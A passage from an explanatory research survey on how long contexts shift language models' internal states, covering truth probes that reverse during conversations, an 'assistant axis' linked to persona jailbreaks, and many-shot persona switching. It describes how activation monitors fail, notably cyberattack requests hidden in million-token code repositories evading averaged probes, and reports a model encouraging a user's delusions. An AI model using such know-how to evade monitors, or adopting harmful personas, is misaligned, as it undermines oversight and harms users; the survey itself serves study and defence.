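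In the formula, the average shift $\bar c$ is the same for every question, so it changes the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative" by a fixed amount. Any difference in that gap between reviews must come from $q$, the state without examples. The model had therefore computed much of the sentiment without any examples, and adding the average shift was enough to make it answer with the label words.

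However, the researchers calculated these scores outside the model and never put the combined state back into it. The 86% shows that the two parts contain enough information for most answers, but not that the model combines them this way. In their instruction experiment, by contrast, Cheng and Kriegeskorte let the model continue from altered states.

### How much distant text changes later states

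All these prompts repeat a clear pattern, but in ordinary documents the states may depend much less on distant text. In an early study, *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) shuffled the earlier tokens of a text and compared the states at later tokens with those from the original. Shuffling keeps the same words and leaves the general topic largely intact, so the test measures the effect of word order.

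Sun and Hsieh used cosine similarity, but subtracted the average similarity between states of different tokens, because in some layers all states point in nearly the same direction. A similarity of 0.95 between the original and shuffled runs indicates little change if states of different tokens have an average similarity of 0.30. If that average is 0.99, shuffling changed the state more than switching to another token typically would.

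When Llama 3.1 models read books, shuffling distant text hardly changed the later states, while shuffling text close to the measured tokens changed them sharply. Small recurrent models behaved similarly, but small hybrids of recurrent and attention layers responded more gradually to text at all distances. A larger response isn't necessarily better, since Llama 3 8B responded strongly to distant text beyond its training length of about 8,000 tokens, which Sun and Hsieh attribute to noise from that text.

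The result for books is an average over about 100,000 tokens, most of which a model can probably predict from the preceding sentences. The average could hide a large effect on the few tokens that depend on an earlier chapter. When Sun and Hsieh instead used random tokens with a repeating string, shuffling changed the later states more as the text grew longer, in the Llama models as well. Longer texts contained more repetitions of the string, and nothing else in them could help predict the next token.

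## Can a long conversation change what the model represents as true?

Distances between internal states can show that earlier text changed them, but not whether the model now treats different claims as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested for this change using a probe that separates true answers from false ones. They replayed conversations in which a model makes dubious claims and applied the probe after each turn. The probe still separated true from false answers about general facts, but on the topic of the conversation it came to score false answers above true ones.

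### Questions with both answers

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. This gave them equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. After removing ambiguous questions by hand, they had a general set, with questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and a set for each conversation's topic, with questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

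For each question, they wrote "Yes" into the model's reply in one run and "No" in another, and saved the state at that word. The model thus processes both the true and the false answer, whichever it would have chosen itself. A linear probe fitted on 90% of the general questions gives each answer $a$ to a question $q$ a score $\phi(q,a)$, which is higher the more the state resembles those of true answers. The margin score adds up the differences between the true answer $a^+$ and the false answer $a^-$:

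$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

Here is an example with two questions and invented scores.

| Question (true answer) | Before: true, false | Difference | After: true, false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can chakras heal a broken bone? (No) | 2, −1 | 3 | −2, 1 | −3 |
| Did the idea of chakras originate in India? (Yes) | 1, −1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Margin | | 5 | | −2 |

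The margin turns negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. Adding the same number to every score leaves the margin unchanged, which is useful because one of the conversations lowered the scores of both true and false answers.

Appended text can't change a model's earlier states, so a negative margin late in a conversation doesn't mean that the model has revised them. The researchers append the same questions to longer and longer parts of the conversation, and the questions get different states each time.

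### The opposite-day control

In an empty chat, the true answer is usually also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe may detect which answer is expected rather than which is true. To show this, Lampinen and colleagues wrote a three-turn prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and two wrong answers follow, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this prompt, a probe fitted only in an empty chat had a negative margin on new science questions, meaning it scored false answers above true ones. The same happened with a direction fitted on questions about ethics.

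They therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training set, still labeling each answer by whether it was factually true. The new probe had to score true answers higher whether or not the prompt called for false ones. This rules out a direction that reverses on opposite day, but the new probe's direction could still reverse in another kind of context.

### What changed in Gemma 3 27B

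The main tests used two conversations that Gemma 3 27B hadn't produced. In the first, from a 2024 paper by Shanahan and Singler, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. The margin on general questions stayed positive throughout both, while the margin on each conversation's own topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed too:

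| Questions | Empty chat | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

A model that was only confused would get about half of these questions right, but Gemma got every question about chakras wrong (0%). The result for consciousness is weaker, because a score of 36.4% could be 8 right answers out of 22, and guessing would do that badly about one time in seven. It is also less clear which answers about a model's consciousness are true, which is partly why the researchers included the chakra conversation.

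The effect spread somewhat beyond the topic. The general set includes questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?", and accuracy on these fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model called itself a god.

Part of the stability of general facts comes from the method. The researchers chose the probe's layer partly by how well it classified general questions in these same conversations, so they were less likely to choose a layer where general facts had also reversed. However, a comparison across layers shows the same pattern. True and false answers become separable around layers 24 to 26, a third or a little more of the way through the model, and the reversal on the conversation's topic persists from there through the later layers.

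### Scripts, stories and smaller models

The margins changed in much the same way whether Gemma was given the replayed script of the consciousness conversation or generated its own replies to the user's side of it. The model therefore doesn't need to have written the conversation for the margins to change.

Stories moved the margins much less than the conversations did. The margins hardly moved after the model answered a user's request with a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. Strange content in the prompt is therefore not enough by itself to produce the larger shifts. The comparison isn't exact, because the stories also differ from the conversations in subject and wording.

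Among smaller Gemma 3 models, the 12B version showed a weaker reversal and the 4B version hardly changed, perhaps because small models use their context less in general. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty chat, so there was nothing to reverse. The evidence from full conversations therefore comes from one model family.

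In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues changed the states. They fitted a direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". Adding this direction in an empty chat pushed Gemma towards "yes" on the chakra questions, but adding it after the chakra conversation pushed Gemma towards "no". On the consciousness questions, the intervention worked the same way before and after the conversation. A researcher who has tested an intervention in one long context therefore can't assume it will work the same way in another. The experiment doesn't show whether the states at the answer word affect the output, because it used a different direction at a different position.

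### A changed belief, a role or a faulty measure

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversal more likely comes from the model playing a role than from a change in its beliefs. They replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was, whereas a lasting change of belief shouldn't reverse with every message. Bigelow and others (2025) instead describe similar shifts as updates to a model's beliefs about hidden features of its context.

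A single exchange could also undo much of the effect. The researchers added a message to the end of the chakra conversation saying that the model had been under evaluation, and a reply in which the model criticised its earlier claims. The margin on the chakra questions moved most of the way back towards zero but stayed negative. The margin on general facts also fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so the probe's scores can change without a similar change in the model's answers.

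But the probe might measure how well an answer fits what the current speaker has been saying, rather than truth as seen from a role. This fit normally goes along with truth, and it would produce the same swings in the argument. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives some support to this alternative. Tran fitted a probe on the first answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to trivia questions, then left it unchanged for the second turn. If the probe measured truth, its score should rise only when a wrong answer becomes right. The score did rise then, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the user simply asked again and the model kept its wrong answer. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true. The pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on new questions, and results from Llama-3-8B supported it after some cleaning of the answers, but it did not hold for four other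 models.

Other evidence shows that a model can play a role without a large change in what a truth probe detects. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as Charles Darwin, and used a probe to score false claims that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". A detailed instruction made the model adopt the character's identity in every test, and worked examples with biographical facts could also do so, but neither changed the truth scores much. Even fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of such claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Training on narrowly harmful data that made the model misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment, raised the scores of falsehoods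 about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28.

These results seem to conflict with the reversal in Gemma. The content of the prompts may matter more than where the statements appear. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts describe who a character is, whereas the model in the chakra conversation had spent several turns making the kind of claims that the questions are about. Placement is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results whether the statements are in the user's message, where the character doesn't assert them, or in the model's reply. Testing both kinds of prompt with the same probe and model would settle whether their content explains the conflict.

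The order of changes across layers could also help distinguish a role from a belief. When Yang and colleagues told Llama to lie, the truth direction matched the honest one at first and reversed only in later layers. The same happened when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it played a salesperson with a motive to exaggerate. The model seems to retrieve the fact and then transform it to suit the role. Lampinen and colleagues found no such honest stage, since the topic's answers had already reversed at the first layers where their probe worked. However, the probe can't read earlier layers, so it would have missed an honest stage there.

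Asking a model to drop its role doesn't settle the question either. *Believed but Not Said*, an October 2026 study, questioned models privately after a group discussion. When a model answered falsely, the researchers asked again for what it believed itself, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed false while 9.1% became true. More should have changed if the false answers were only a performance for the group. But the discussion and the model's assigned persona were still in the prompt, so the model may have continued the role.

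The evidence counts against a lasting change of belief, but it doesn't show whether the model was playing a role or the measure was faulty. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and don't know the mechanism. They read the model's internal states after the answer had appeared, so they can't say whether those states cause anything. Asking the question may also have changed the role the model was playing.

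### The direction of the default assistant

If conversations do shift a model's role, it should be possible to measure the shift without asking about facts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates a model's usual persona, a helpful AI assistant, from other characters. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They kept the answers that fitted the role and averaged the states over all answer tokens. The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

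$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

Pushing the models' states away from the assistant end of this axis made the models more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace. Pushing the states towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training.

To track the states along the axis over time, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. In all three models, the states stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

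The movement doesn't necessarily build up gradually, though. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Demanding that the model reflect on its own nature pushed the states away from the assistant end, and asking for a checklist brought them back. In one conversation, the opening message made Qwen play a broker who facilitates insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the states returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Earlier text still matters indirectly, because it shapes what the user asks next.

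The correlation between distance from the assistant end and harmful behaviour ranges from 0.39 to 0.52. The role also matters. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gives more harmful answers as the demon.

As a remedy, the researchers set a lower limit $\tau$ on how far a state may move from the assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(h\cdot v - \tau,\;0\big)$$

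Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the minimum is 5. A state with $h\cdot v = 2$ gets $3v$ added, which raises $h\cdot v$ to 5, and a state with $h\cdot v = 6$ is unchanged. Applying this minimum in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. In a replay of a conversation where Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about awakening an AI, Qwen no longer encouraged them with the minimum applied.

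The axis measures resemblance to the assistant, not truth. Philosophical conversations about AI move a model along this axis, and in Gemma 3 they also reverse the factuality scores. However, these findings come from two studies that used different models, and neither tracked both measures. If applying the limit during the chakra conversation kept the factuality margin positive, this would be strong evidence that the change of role causes the reversal. The axis study also used simulated users, and its three models answered without reasoning at length first.

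### What models say after long reading or discussion

The internal states of the leading commercial models aren't public, but researchers can compare the models' answers before and after a long context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position, gave them a task, and then asked again. They also checked actions, such as which tool a model chose when the choice implied a position. The table gives the share of cases in which the stated position changed, then the share in which the action changed.

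| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7%, 40.6% | 72.7%, 43.3% | 13.5%, 10.1% | 1.7%, 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9%, 40.0% | 27.2%, 37.8% | 18.4%, 17.8% | 10.6%, 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4%, 23.9% | 37.8%, 25.0% | 12.2%, 9.1% | 10.1%, 8.1% |

GPT-5's stated position shifted only 1.7% after web research, which suggests that asking it the same question twice rarely changes its answer and that chance explains little of its larger shifts. The columns aren't fully comparable, because debate and persuasion covered moral dilemmas and safety questions on which models tend to disagree, while reading and research covered 51 political questions.

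More context didn't always produce more change. Models' stated positions shifted mostly in the first rounds of persuasion, while their actions kept changing over ten rounds. The shift from reading two conservative books generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while the shift from two progressive books appeared early or not at all. Most models started closer to the progressive positions, which left less room to move in that direction.

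Geng and colleagues also tested which sentences caused the shift. When they masked up to 200 sentences closest to each political question, Grok 4 still changed its position after conservative texts in 90% of 30 comparisons, the same rate as with the full text. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information, but this is weak evidence because a book of 80,000 words has about 4,000 sentences, and many relevant ones would remain. The 200 closest sentences alone also produced a shift in 90% of cases for conservative texts, but did so less often for progressive ones.

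*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports similar instability over shorter exchanges, with only 31.5% of conversations keeping the same verdict from the first turn to the fifth. For factual answers, the user's words matter more than the number of turns. Tran kept asking Qwen2.5-7B about 81 mistakes it had already repeated once, and by the fifth turn it had corrected two of them. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%.

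These studies measure what models say and do, and Geng and colleagues point out that a stated belief may differ from an internal one. Their results would look the same if the model had only adopted the position of the text it read last. The reversal in Gemma may be the internal change that accompanies this behaviour, but nobody has yet measured both on the same tasks.

### Monitors fitted on short prompts

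Developers use probes as monitors because they take little extra compute, since the model has already computed the states. In the chakra conversation, a monitor that checks answers for truth would approve the false answers and flag the true ones, while still passing any routine check on general facts. Sparse features carry the same risk if their meaning changes with context, as Lubana and colleagues also argue. Fitting the direction without labels does not solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues tried a method that looks for a direction with consistent answers to yes/no questions, and after the conversations it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

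A long prompt can also make a monitor fail even when the direction it uses still works. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
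|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained the same way, but using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Best window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging dilutes the attack's score, which explains the first row. Suppose 500 tokens of an attack score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. With 500 other tokens the average is 1.5, but with 900,000 it is −0.997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but then any one of a million tokens can cause a false alarm. Averaging within short windows is a compromise. It also works without training on long prompts, which raised the cost 22-fold.

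The window method's success shows that the attack tokens still had recognisable states after hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The earlier probe failed because of how it combined the scores. Combining them differently wouldn't help where the scores themselves have reversed. Attacks that built up over several turns also remained harder to detect than attacks hidden in padding. The window probe missed 26% of these multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% when it read the text. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest sending uncertain cases to a language model. Doing this for 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty.

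When the direction has changed, researchers can refit the probe on the kind of context where they will use it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe trained on three-line contexts performed near chance on complete conversations. The overall pattern in the states reappeared when the researchers repeated their analysis on the complete conversations, so the information was still present even though the old probe couldn't detect it. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion and found that neighbouring turns had the most similar directions. Its main analysis therefore uses one direction fitted on all turns together.

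Other designs use more than one state. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that carries information forward through long agent transcripts and is trained on labels for individual chunks. Yang and colleagues classified how a state changes across the layers, and distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77% with new wordings of the instruction, and to 68% when they trained the classifier on models explicitly told to lie and tested it on models that only had a motive to lie.

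All these remedies depend on having the right contexts in the training data. The probe in the chakra conversation reversed even though it had also been trained on a second context, opposite day, to make it more robust. Developers could also test a monitor during use by copying the conversation so far and appending questions with known answers. This wouldn't disturb the original conversation, but the questions would have to be about its topic, since the monitor could give correct results on general facts and still have reversed on that topic.

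## Does more context keep pushing the model further?

How much further a model shifts as its prompt grows depends partly on what the added text contains. A new report can add evidence and a new worked example can make the task clearer, but a repeated sentence adds no new information.

### What a second report is worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reports support it, each from a source that is right 65% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the claim is true stays at 65%. If the sources make their errors independently, it rises to 0.65²/(0.65² + 0.35²), or 77.5%. The reports may be identical in both cases. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the reports and their accuracy can give the right probability in both cases, so a reader also needs to know where the reports came from.

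Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. Together, $k$ such sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.3$, three sources are worth 1.9, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. An ideal reader would therefore also respond less and less to related reports, and not at all to exact copies after the first.

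### Why repetition levels off in one attention head

An attention head computes a weighted average, so each new copy of a sentence changes its output less than the one before. In this invented example, a head's output is a single number, and positive numbers favour the answer that the repeated sentence asserts. The question's tokens have a total weight of 90 before the softmax divides by the sum, and a value of −1. Each copy of the sentence has a weight of 10 and a value of +1. After $N$ copies, the output is

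$$o(N)=\frac{10N-90}{10N+90}=\frac{N-9}{N+9}$$

The value rises from −1 with no copies to 0 after 9 copies and 0.83 after 100, but the next 900 raise it only to 0.98, and it can never exceed 1.

Suppose the last token's own state adds a fixed number to this output, and the model gives the asserted answer when the total is positive. If the fixed number is 0.9, the first copy changes the answer. If it is −0.5, the change takes 28 copies, and if it is −1.2, no number of copies is enough.

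### The convergence theorem

Hu and colleagues, in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, extend this result from one head to a whole transformer. Their prompts consist of a question, a block of text repeated $N$ times and a short cue such as "Answer:". They prove that the state at the last token, $h_\ell^{(N)}$, approaches a finite limit at every layer $\ell$:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} h_\ell^{(N)} = h_\ell^{(\infty)}$$

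In the simplest case, the prompt repeats a single token, so every position has the same value in the first layer, and any weighted average of these values equals that value. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) uses this to show that, with rotary encoding, the attention output stays the same however long the prompt is.

With a longer block and a question in front, the proof has to work upwards through the layers. In layer 1, all copies have the same keys and values, because these depend only on the tokens. The last token's score for a given word of the block therefore varies between copies only with distance, as the bounded sum of waves that rotary encoding produces. The copies are evenly spaced, so a wave that turns by an angle $\varphi$ from one copy to the next averages out:

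$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}e^{i\varphi k}\right|\le\frac{2}{N\,|1-e^{i\varphi}|}$$

The exception is a wave that makes a whole number of turns between copies, which has the same value at each of them. Either way, its average settles. The softmax uses $e^{\mathrm{score}}$, which sums of waves can approximate as closely as needed, so its average over the copies settles too. If $\mu_j$ is this average for the $j$-th token of the block and $v_j$ is that token's value, the head's output approaches

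$$\frac{\sum_j \mu_j v_j}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

The question and the cue have a fixed number of tokens with bounded attention scores, so their share of the attention falls to zero as the context grows. The MLP's output settles because its input does, so the output of layer 1 settles too.

In layer 2, the copies are no longer identical, because a late copy has more text before it than an early one. But the averaging argument also applies to the tokens inside the block, so their states approach a limit from one copy to the next. For any chosen tolerance, all copies after some point match to within that tolerance. The number of earlier copies is fixed, so their share of the attention shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows. The averages in layer 2 therefore converge too, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

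The theorem assumes a deterministic causal model that gets positional information only from rotary encoding. The MLPs and rescaling steps must respond smoothly to small changes, the states must stay within a fixed bound, and the context window must be infinite, which is not true of any real model. The proof also doesn't cover models that sharpen their attention scores as the context grows, because those scores have no fixed bound.

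Much of the conclusion follows from the assumption that the states are bounded. The gap between two answers' logits is the dot product of the final state and a fixed vector, so it can't grow without limit, whatever the prompt contains. The theorem also shows that the gap settles to a fixed value under repetition. Since the bound applies to new evidence too, the theorem alone doesn't show that models treat repetition differently from new evidence.

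The proof by Hu and colleagues implies that the limit does not depend on the question, although they describe it as if it does. The question's share of attention falls to zero both at the last token and in the late copies, so the question has no effect on the limit unless the repeated block contains it. If two different questions are each followed by endless copies of "'Five' is true" and the same cue, the model must give the same next-word probabilities for both. An answer that is unchanged after 1,000 copies could therefore still change later. For example, if each copy has 7 tokens, a single question token with an attention score 10 points higher than theirs still receives 76% of a head's attention after 1,000 copies.

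### Tests with up to 1,000 copies

Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of questions. One prompt contains a question about how many months Joseph Melville Broughton served as a United States senator, followed by copies of "'Five' is true".

They first measured how many layers had settled by $N=1{,}000$, comparing the remaining variation in a layer's contribution to the logit gap with the total shift. With a tolerance of 0.1, 87% to 100% of layers had settled, depending on the model, the questions and the part of the layer. With a tolerance of 0.01, 34% to 95% had. The next-token probabilities also stopped changing noticeably. This fits the theorem, although many layers were still moving slightly.

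They then estimated the logit gap at infinite repetition and used its sign to predict whether the model would switch to the asserted answer. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models.

| Possible change of answer | N = 500 | N = 750 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| Right to wrong | 82.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Wrong to right | 80.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |

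This test is weaker than it appears because the estimator takes the last token's state at each layer and the last copy's keys and values from the run whose answer it predicts. It then recomputes the attention output as if all earlier copies were identical to the last one, so close agreement with the run mainly confirms that the copies have become interchangeable. Predicting the answer after 1,000 copies from a run with 20 would be a much harder test.

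The accuracy should also be compared with a baseline that always predicts a switch. Hu and colleagues report F1 scores, which ignore correct negative predictions (presumably that the answer will stay the same). Combining F1 with accuracy shows that more than 90% of the correct predictions were positive for five of the six models at $N=1{,}000$, so the baseline would have been about as accurate for those models. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B produced a substantial number of both outcomes.

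### When new examples tip the balance

New examples can produce a much sharper change. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 exchanges in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt. Each exchange asked whether a new statement was something the assistant would say, and the assistant answered as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist. The researchers also steered the model by adding a direction for the persona to the state at one layer, with strength $m$.

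They treat both methods as changes to a single belief about which persona the model should adopt. The model starts with some odds in favour of the persona. Each example counts as evidence and multiplies the odds, while steering changes the starting odds. If $p$ is the probability of the persona's answer after $N$ examples, their formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the logarithm of the starting odds, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the examples. An ideal reader who treated the examples as independent evidence would give each of them equal weight, so $\alpha$ would be 0. Bigelow and colleagues let $\alpha$ be larger because earlier studies found that later examples count for less. The persona's answer becomes the more likely one at

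$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the crossover comes at 16 examples. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds lowers it to 4 examples, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to 36.

| Examples (invented values) | Without steering | With steering of +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 95.3% |
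| 36 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 99.99% |

The two effects add up in log odds, but not in probability. The same steering raises the probability by less than 5 points without examples, by 45 points at 4 or 16 examples, and hardly at all at 64. A small change can therefore have a large effect near the crossover. The table also shows that behaviour can change abruptly without an abrupt change inside the model, since the log odds rise smoothly and at a slowing rate throughout.

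To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants for each persona while leaving out some steering strengths, then predicted the results at those strengths. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas, and the correlation for crossovers was 0.97. The formula fitted two other small models nearly as well, except that the correlation for crossovers in Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, and the formula still predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.

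This is good evidence that examples and moderate steering combine additively. However, the fit uses averages over 100 sets of examples, so a single conversation may switch earlier or later than the curve suggests. Very strong steering breaks the formula and pushes answers towards 50%, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. The test covers predictions for new steering strengths but not for longer prompts. By 128 examples, the probability is so close to 1 that it would look almost the same whether the log odds kept growing or levelled off. The formula therefore doesn't conflict with bounded states within the tested range.

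The fit also doesn't show that the model performs Bayesian inference, since any process that gradually raises a logit produces a similar S-shaped curve. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs from a prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models are more consistent with the rule, so the approximation may improve with scale.

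### Accuracy with hundreds of examples

The persona examples all favour one behaviour that the model can already produce. When examples have to teach the model a task, adding more can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Adding examples works best for classification. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that accuracy rose steadily as they added labelled texts to the prompt, up to 128. When the examples were worked solutions to mathematics problems, the results depended on the model. Models without a separate reasoning phase, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, were unstable and often got worse. Reasoning models mostly improved. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. With the same 128 solutions but reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8%.

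Chung and colleagues also tried choosing examples whose questions resembled the new one. This improved classification but hurt reasoning, probably because similar-looking problems can need different methods. When they shuffled the examples into five random orders, they found that as the number of examples grew, the order mattered less for classification and more for reasoning. A longer prompt can therefore make the result less predictable even when average accuracy improves.

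Several studies found that performance declines once the prompt contains more than a few hundred examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512, and Qwen2.5-7B performed best with 256 on a language-inference task. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop beyond 900 examples, though a 14-billion-parameter model declined less than one with 7 billion. These models are small and old by late 2026 standards, so current models may peak with more examples.

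Some of the decline comes from length and distraction. In one comparison in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, to match the length of the prompt with random examples, restored accuracy to about 68.1%. But this also removed some of the examples' content, so the test can't fully separate the effects of length and distraction.

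A single instruction can also do more than hundreds of examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, for instance by swapping plus and times. Qwen2.5 72B scored 51.3% with 512 examples of the new rule, and 81.7% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples.

Newer models can use much longer contexts, but the benefit doesn't necessarily keep growing. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with context windows of 200,000 and a million tokens. With the larger window, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both versions could also save notes in files, which probably reduced the difference. *ATLAS* (2026), which tested 26 models on up to a million tokens, found that as the context grows, a model may keep learning from examples but get worse at finding evidence.

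### Can models tell copies from confirmation?

Repetition can do harm long before its effect levels off. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, even though the repetition added no new source. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

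Models also differ in whether they treat copies and new wordings alike. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three, but acceptance didn't rise steadily after that. With three identical reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of 80 false claims, and with three differently worded ones it accepted all of them. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% with copies but only 34% with different wordings. Different wording doesn't prove that reports are independent, so Gemini may have responded to variety alone. Gemini did take account of a note about the reports' common origin, but the two small models ignored it.

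Current models can weigh dependent reports well when the prompt describes the dependence precisely. Shao and colleagues showed four models six reports from two sources and told them how accurate and how closely related the reports were. When the errors were independent, an instruction to count each source only once increased the average squared error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044. Following that rule exactly would produce an error of the same size, so the two models must have been almost exactly right without the instruction. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent but more accurate when the reports were exact copies. Ordinary documents rarely state such figures, so these results may not carry over to them.

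The evidence that the effect of added context levels off is strongest for exact repetition, where both the averaging argument and the measured states support it. Examples of a single behaviour can quickly switch the model to that behaviour once they outweigh its initial preference, and the behaviour's probability then has little room to rise. The effect keeps growing longest when each addition contains something new that the model can use, as with labelled texts or, for reasoning models, worked solutions. However, these findings come from different models and tasks. A direct comparison would test one model on copies, new examples and independent reports, each with the same number of tokens, and track both its answers and its internal states.

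## How can a real mechanism be told from mere movement of the states?

A change in a model's internal states is weak evidence of a mechanism, because almost any added text changes them. If filler at the start of a prompt receives 10% of a head's attention in the first layer, the head's output moves a tenth of the way towards the attention-weighted average of the filler's value vectors, whatever the filler contains. Later layers then start from different states and add further differences. To show that a change matters, a researcher has to compare it with the change that irrelevant text causes, then alter the states directly and check whether the model's answer changes too.

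### Random text as a control

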